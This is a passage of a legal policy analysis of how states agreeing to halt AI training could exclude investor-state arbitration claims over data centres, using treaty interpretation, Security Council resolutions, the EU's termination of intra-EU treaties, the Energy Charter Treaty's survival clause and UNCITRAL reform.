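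A joint interpretation is quicker. Under Article 31(3)(a), a tribunal interpreting a treaty must take into account any later agreement between the parties on its meaning. In June 2024, EU governments set out their reading of the Energy Charter Treaty in a declaration. The Belgian Foreign Ministry's *Energy Charter Treaty member states sign declaration and initial inter se agreement* explains that a declaration has immediate effect, while ratifying an agreement takes longer.

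But an interpretation has to explain words already in the treaty. Two governments could plausibly declare that a good-faith training halt is not an indirect expropriation, though they could hardly declare that a clause allowing investors to arbitrate prevents them from doing so. And a tribunal may reject even a plausible reading that both governments share, as the majority did in Eco Oro's case against Colombia.

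Without any amendment or declaration, a state could still ask the tribunal to read the old treaty together with the halt agreement. Article 31(3)(c) requires tribunals to consider relevant rules of international law that apply between the parties, and the tribunal in Uruguay's tobacco case applied the police powers doctrine on this basis. If the investor's home state had also promised to halt training, the investor would struggle to argue that the halt was unfair. The state would still have to go through the arbitration, and its argument would be much weaker if the home state had not joined the agreement.

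The rule must also be relevant to the treaty. In January 2026 a Singapore court refused to read the Energy Charter Treaty in light of EU law. According to Mondaq's *Singapore Court Upholds Intra-EU ECT Arbitration Award, Dismisses Objections Based On Komstroy*, the court reasoned that EU law takes priority only within the EU's own system. That objection would not apply to a worldwide halt agreement, which would be an ordinary treaty.

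### What a Security Council resolution would change

The UN Security Council could also bind outsiders. The UN Charter requires every member to carry out the Council's decisions, and Article 103 gives Charter obligations priority over those in any other treaty. In the Lockerbie case, Libya relied on an aviation treaty to resist handing over two suspects in the bombing, while the Council had ordered it to cooperate. In a preliminary ruling in 1992, the International Court of Justice accepted that the Charter's priority extends to Council decisions.

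A resolution that only ordered a halt would probably not be enough. A government can stop AI training and still pay the owner of the data centre, so a tribunal could find that the two duties do not conflict. The resolution would have to bar the claims as well. The Security Council did something similar in 1991, when it told all states in Resolution 687 to ensure that Iraq, and people and companies there, could not win claims over contracts that the sanctions had disrupted. Those sanctions were a response to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, however, so barring claims by investors whose governments had done nothing wrong would go further.

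The Security Council would have to find a threat to peace. Nine of its fifteen members would have to vote for the resolution, without a veto from any of the five permanent members. This seems realistic only if the United States and China already supported the halt. Even then, owners would need a fair hearing. In the Kadi case (2008), the EU's highest court annulled an EU regulation carrying out Security Council sanctions, as far as it concerned the claimants, partly because they had been given no chance to answer the accusations against them.

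### How EU states ended treaties with one another

The largest coordinated change to investment treaties so far followed the Achmea ruling of March 6, 2018, against investor arbitration within the EU. On May 5, 2020, 23 member states signed an agreement to end about 130 treaties, according to Fieldfisher's *The termination of intra-EU BITs*. Denmark ratified it the next day and Portugal more than two years later. The Treaty Database's *Agreement for the termination of bilateral investment treaties between the member states* (2020) shows that it was in force for all 23 by October 2022.

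The European Union's *Agreement for the termination of Bilateral Investment Treaties between the Member States* (2020) also cancelled the treaties' survival clauses, which would otherwise have protected existing investments for years after termination. It did the same for treaties that states had already ended.

The agreement left alone cases that had finished before the date of the Achmea ruling. It treated cases that began on or after that date as having no legal basis, even though the states signed more than two years later. An investor whose case began before the ruling and was still pending could suspend it and ask to negotiate a settlement with the help of a neutral facilitator, or drop it and sue in a national court, even if the usual time limit had passed. A halt agreement could copy the national court option so that owners who lost access to arbitration could still bring their claims.

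The EU's example offers limited encouragement for a halt agreement, because the states in one might have no common court or property law. EU members shared a court that had already declared the arbitration clauses unlawful, and their investors kept the protection of EU law. Even so, Lithuania's parliament worried that the change might harm investors' rights, and Portugal insisted that expectations formed under the old treaties deserved effective protection.

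*Ending Investor-State Dispute Settlement Mechanisms* (Mehranvar 2026) proposes that other states use the EU agreement as a model for ending investor arbitration entirely. It cites a review of 74 studies that found investment treaties had a negligible or zero effect on foreign investment. If that is right, states would lose little foreign investment by ending the treaties. But a government that values its treaties may still refuse to end them, and a halt agreement needs only the narrow exclusion.

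### Twenty more years under the Energy Charter Treaty

A state that withdraws from an investment treaty on its own cannot cancel the treaty's survival clause, which continues to protect existing investments. The Energy Charter Treaty's clause lasts 20 years. Italy left in 2016, so investments made before it left are protected until 2036. Rockhopper was still able to sue Italy over the company's oil field in 2017 and again in 2025.

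The EU's withdrawal from the Energy Charter Treaty took effect on June 28, 2025. *Unlocking the Investment Arbitration System to Phase Out Fossil Fuels* (Dupré and Kpenou, 2026) lists eleven member states, including France, Germany, Spain and Poland, that have left or announced that they will. In January 2026 the European Commission began legal action against the other 16 for remaining in the treaty.

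Leaving a treaty with such a clause would do little to help a government that plans to halt AI training. AI chips lose most of their value in far less than 20 years, so a cluster already running on the day of withdrawal would stay protected for its whole useful life. Withdrawal would mainly reduce the government's exposure to claims over clusters built later.

EU states have tried to remove the clause among themselves. On February 18, 2026, the EU and every member state except Hungary signed an agreement that the clause has no effect between them. The agreement took effect between Germany and Sweden on June 25, and France and Bulgaria had joined by September, according to the Treaty Database's *Agreement on the interpretation and application of the Energy Charter Treaty* (2026). The agreement's recitals closely follow the conditions in Article 41. According to the text in the European Union's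 *Decision (EU) 2025/1904 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the signatories informed the treaty's other parties, and the agreement does not affect those parties' rights.

The signatories present the agreement as an interpretation of the treaty, saying that its arbitration clause "cannot and never could" apply between EU states. If tribunals accept this reading, it would also end cases that investors have already filed. Cuatrecasas' *The EU reinforces its position against intra-EU arbitration under the ECT* acknowledges that tribunals have so far overwhelmingly rejected it. Mealey's reports that in the German wind power case, whose award ICSID published in July 2026, a majority accepted jurisdiction over Irish and German investors before the tribunal rejected their claim. It is unclear whether tribunals will rule differently on jurisdiction now that the agreement is in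 force.

Courts outside the EU have been no more receptive. In *DNZ v DOA and another* (2026), the Singapore International Commercial Court gave little weight to an earlier declaration by 22 member states, partly because the declaration had left open the question of the Energy Charter Treaty. Switzerland's highest court rejected a similar objection from Spain in 2024.

A halt agreement would be legally stronger if it amended the old treaties from a stated date rather than claiming that they had never allowed such claims. The research institute IISD published a model of this kind in August 2024 for EU and non-EU members of the Energy Charter Treaty. Aceris Law's *What Options Remain for Investor-State Arbitration Under the ECT?* (2026) explains that the model would delete the survival clause between the states that sign, and bar arbitration if either the host state or the investor's home state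 had left the treaty. In April 2026 campaigners were still asking governments to start work on such an agreement (CAN Europe's *Europe Must Address ISDS as a systemic barrier to a Just Transition*).

### Opt-in instruments at UNCITRAL

Amending hundreds of treaties one by one would take years. A single opt-in convention changes every older treaty whose parties have both joined it. Paine and Sheargold cite two examples. The Mauritius Convention applies UN transparency rules to older investment treaties, and an OECD convention updates bilateral tax treaties. About a hundred countries and territories have signed the tax convention, but few states have joined the Mauritius Convention, so governments may not use this method even when it is available.

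UNCITRAL has been working to reform investor arbitration since 2017. Its current plan is a framework convention with separate protocols, and in early 2026 governments confirmed that the new procedural rules would be one of those protocols. They are also negotiating a permanent tribunal. IISD's *UNCITRAL Working Group III Advances ISDS Reform but Progress Remains Slow* describes unresolved disputes over legal costs and a decision to postpone talks on damages. UNCITRAL (2026) reports that the commission has recommended extra meeting time for 2026 and 2027.

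UNCITRAL's draft convention contains an article on additional protocols, so states might later add one that excludes claims over a training halt. Waiting for that would be risky, and a halt agreement could more simply include its own list of treaties. The convention would not solve the problem of outsiders either. According to the dispute-resolution website FICA, delegates discussing treaties that only one party had agreed to bring under the new system generally thought that a new tribunal should have no jurisdiction unless both parties expressly consented.

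### Claims through a subsidiary in an outside state

A company whose home state has joined the halt may still own its data centre through a subsidiary in a state that has not. The Singapore case shows how this could work. The court anonymised the parties, but Aceris Law identifies them as Poland and two British subsidiaries of GreenX, an Australian mining company. GreenX owned 28 percent of a Polish coal project directly and 72 percent through the subsidiaries. It filed a claim under Poland's treaty with Australia, and the subsidiaries filed one under the Energy Charter Treaty the next day.

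The same three arbitrators heard both claims and found Poland liable in each. They awarded the subsidiaries 183 million pounds, 72 percent of what they awarded the parent, and Poland would owe the subsidiaries nothing if it paid the parent in full. If Poland and Australia had excluded such claims beforehand, the subsidiaries could still have claimed the 183 million pounds.

An American developer could be in the same position if it owned its data centre near Seoul through its regional headquarters in Singapore. If the United States and South Korea joined the halt and Singapore did not, the exclusion would end the parent's claim under KORUS, but the subsidiary could still bring one under the trade agreement between Singapore and South Korea.

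A denial-of-benefits clause or the rule against abuse of process would probably not stop this claim if the headquarters did real business in Singapore and had owned the data centre for years. *ISDS Reform Without Remedy* (Mehranvar, 2025) reports that UNCITRAL has discussed tighter rules on denial of benefits and shareholder claims, but that governments were still divided in April 2025.

Members could instead put pressure on the parent company. Each could forbid its own companies to pursue an excluded claim through a foreign subsidiary, and require the parent to hand over anything the subsidiary won. The halt agreement's compensation fund could also refuse to pay an owner until every company in its group had waived its claims. These measures would work against a developer based in a member state, but would not reach an independent investor from an outside state, such as a Swiss pension fund.

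That investor's home state would have to agree to the exclusion. The halt agreement could let states outside it sign only the investor clause, without promising to stop training, and give their investors access to the fund in return. Singapore, the Netherlands and other countries where multinationals often place holding companies would be the obvious ones to approach first, because their signatures might prevent more claims than those of 50 countries whose investors own no data centres abroad.

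An investor from a member state might also invoke a most-favoured-nation clause to claim the same right to arbitrate as investors from non-member states. In Maffezini v. Spain (2000), an Argentine investor used such a clause to avoid an 18-month wait in the Spanish courts, because Spain's treaty with Chile did not require one. Later tribunals have disagreed about how far such clauses apply to arbitration rights, so the exclusion should state that investors cannot use them to avoid it.

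### Rights that investors already hold

Investors will object that the exclusion takes away rights they already hold. They can argue that they chose a country partly for its treaty protection, and that the survival clause was meant to keep governments from withdrawing that protection suddenly.

States can answer that they created these rights and can end them together. The Vienna Convention lets the parties terminate a treaty at any time if all of them consent. It normally preserves rights that arose before termination, but only those of the parties, which are states. Some lawyers reply that investors hold treaty rights of their own. They argue that investors deserve the same protection as third states, whose rights the convention restricts the parties from withdrawing if they were meant to be irrevocable, but the question is unsettled.

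The objection becomes stronger as a claim advances. An owner with no dispute has only a standing offer to arbitrate, which the two states can presumably withdraw together. Once the owner files, the state can no longer withdraw it on its own. The objection is stronger still after a final award. In Stran Greek Refineries v. Greece (1994), the European Court of Human Rights held that Greece had violated a company's property rights by passing a law that cancelled an arbitration award in the company's favour.

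Excluding claims before a halt is therefore much safer than excluding them afterwards. Before a halt, nobody has suffered a loss, and investors can take the exclusion into account when they decide whether to build. Once a halt has been ordered, the government may already have broken the treaty, and the exclusion would cancel compensation it might owe. A tribunal would have good reason to be suspicious if the home state had agreed to such an exclusion only under pressure. The EU's 2020 agreement did apply retroactively by two years, but it was based on a court ruling issued at the start of that period.

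States could exclude claims before they agree on a computing threshold, in a short agreement that applied to any later halt. If a halt began while one country's parliament was still debating ratification, investors from that country could file claims in the meantime. To prevent this, the signatories could apply the exclusion provisionally from the day they signed, as the 2020 agreement allowed EU states to do. Provisional application can have full legal force. In the Yukos cases, the tribunal held Russia to the Energy Charter Treaty, which Russia had signed but never ratified. Some constitutions would not allow a government to apply a treaty provisionally without parliament's approval, so those countries would have to ratify the agreement before the halt began.
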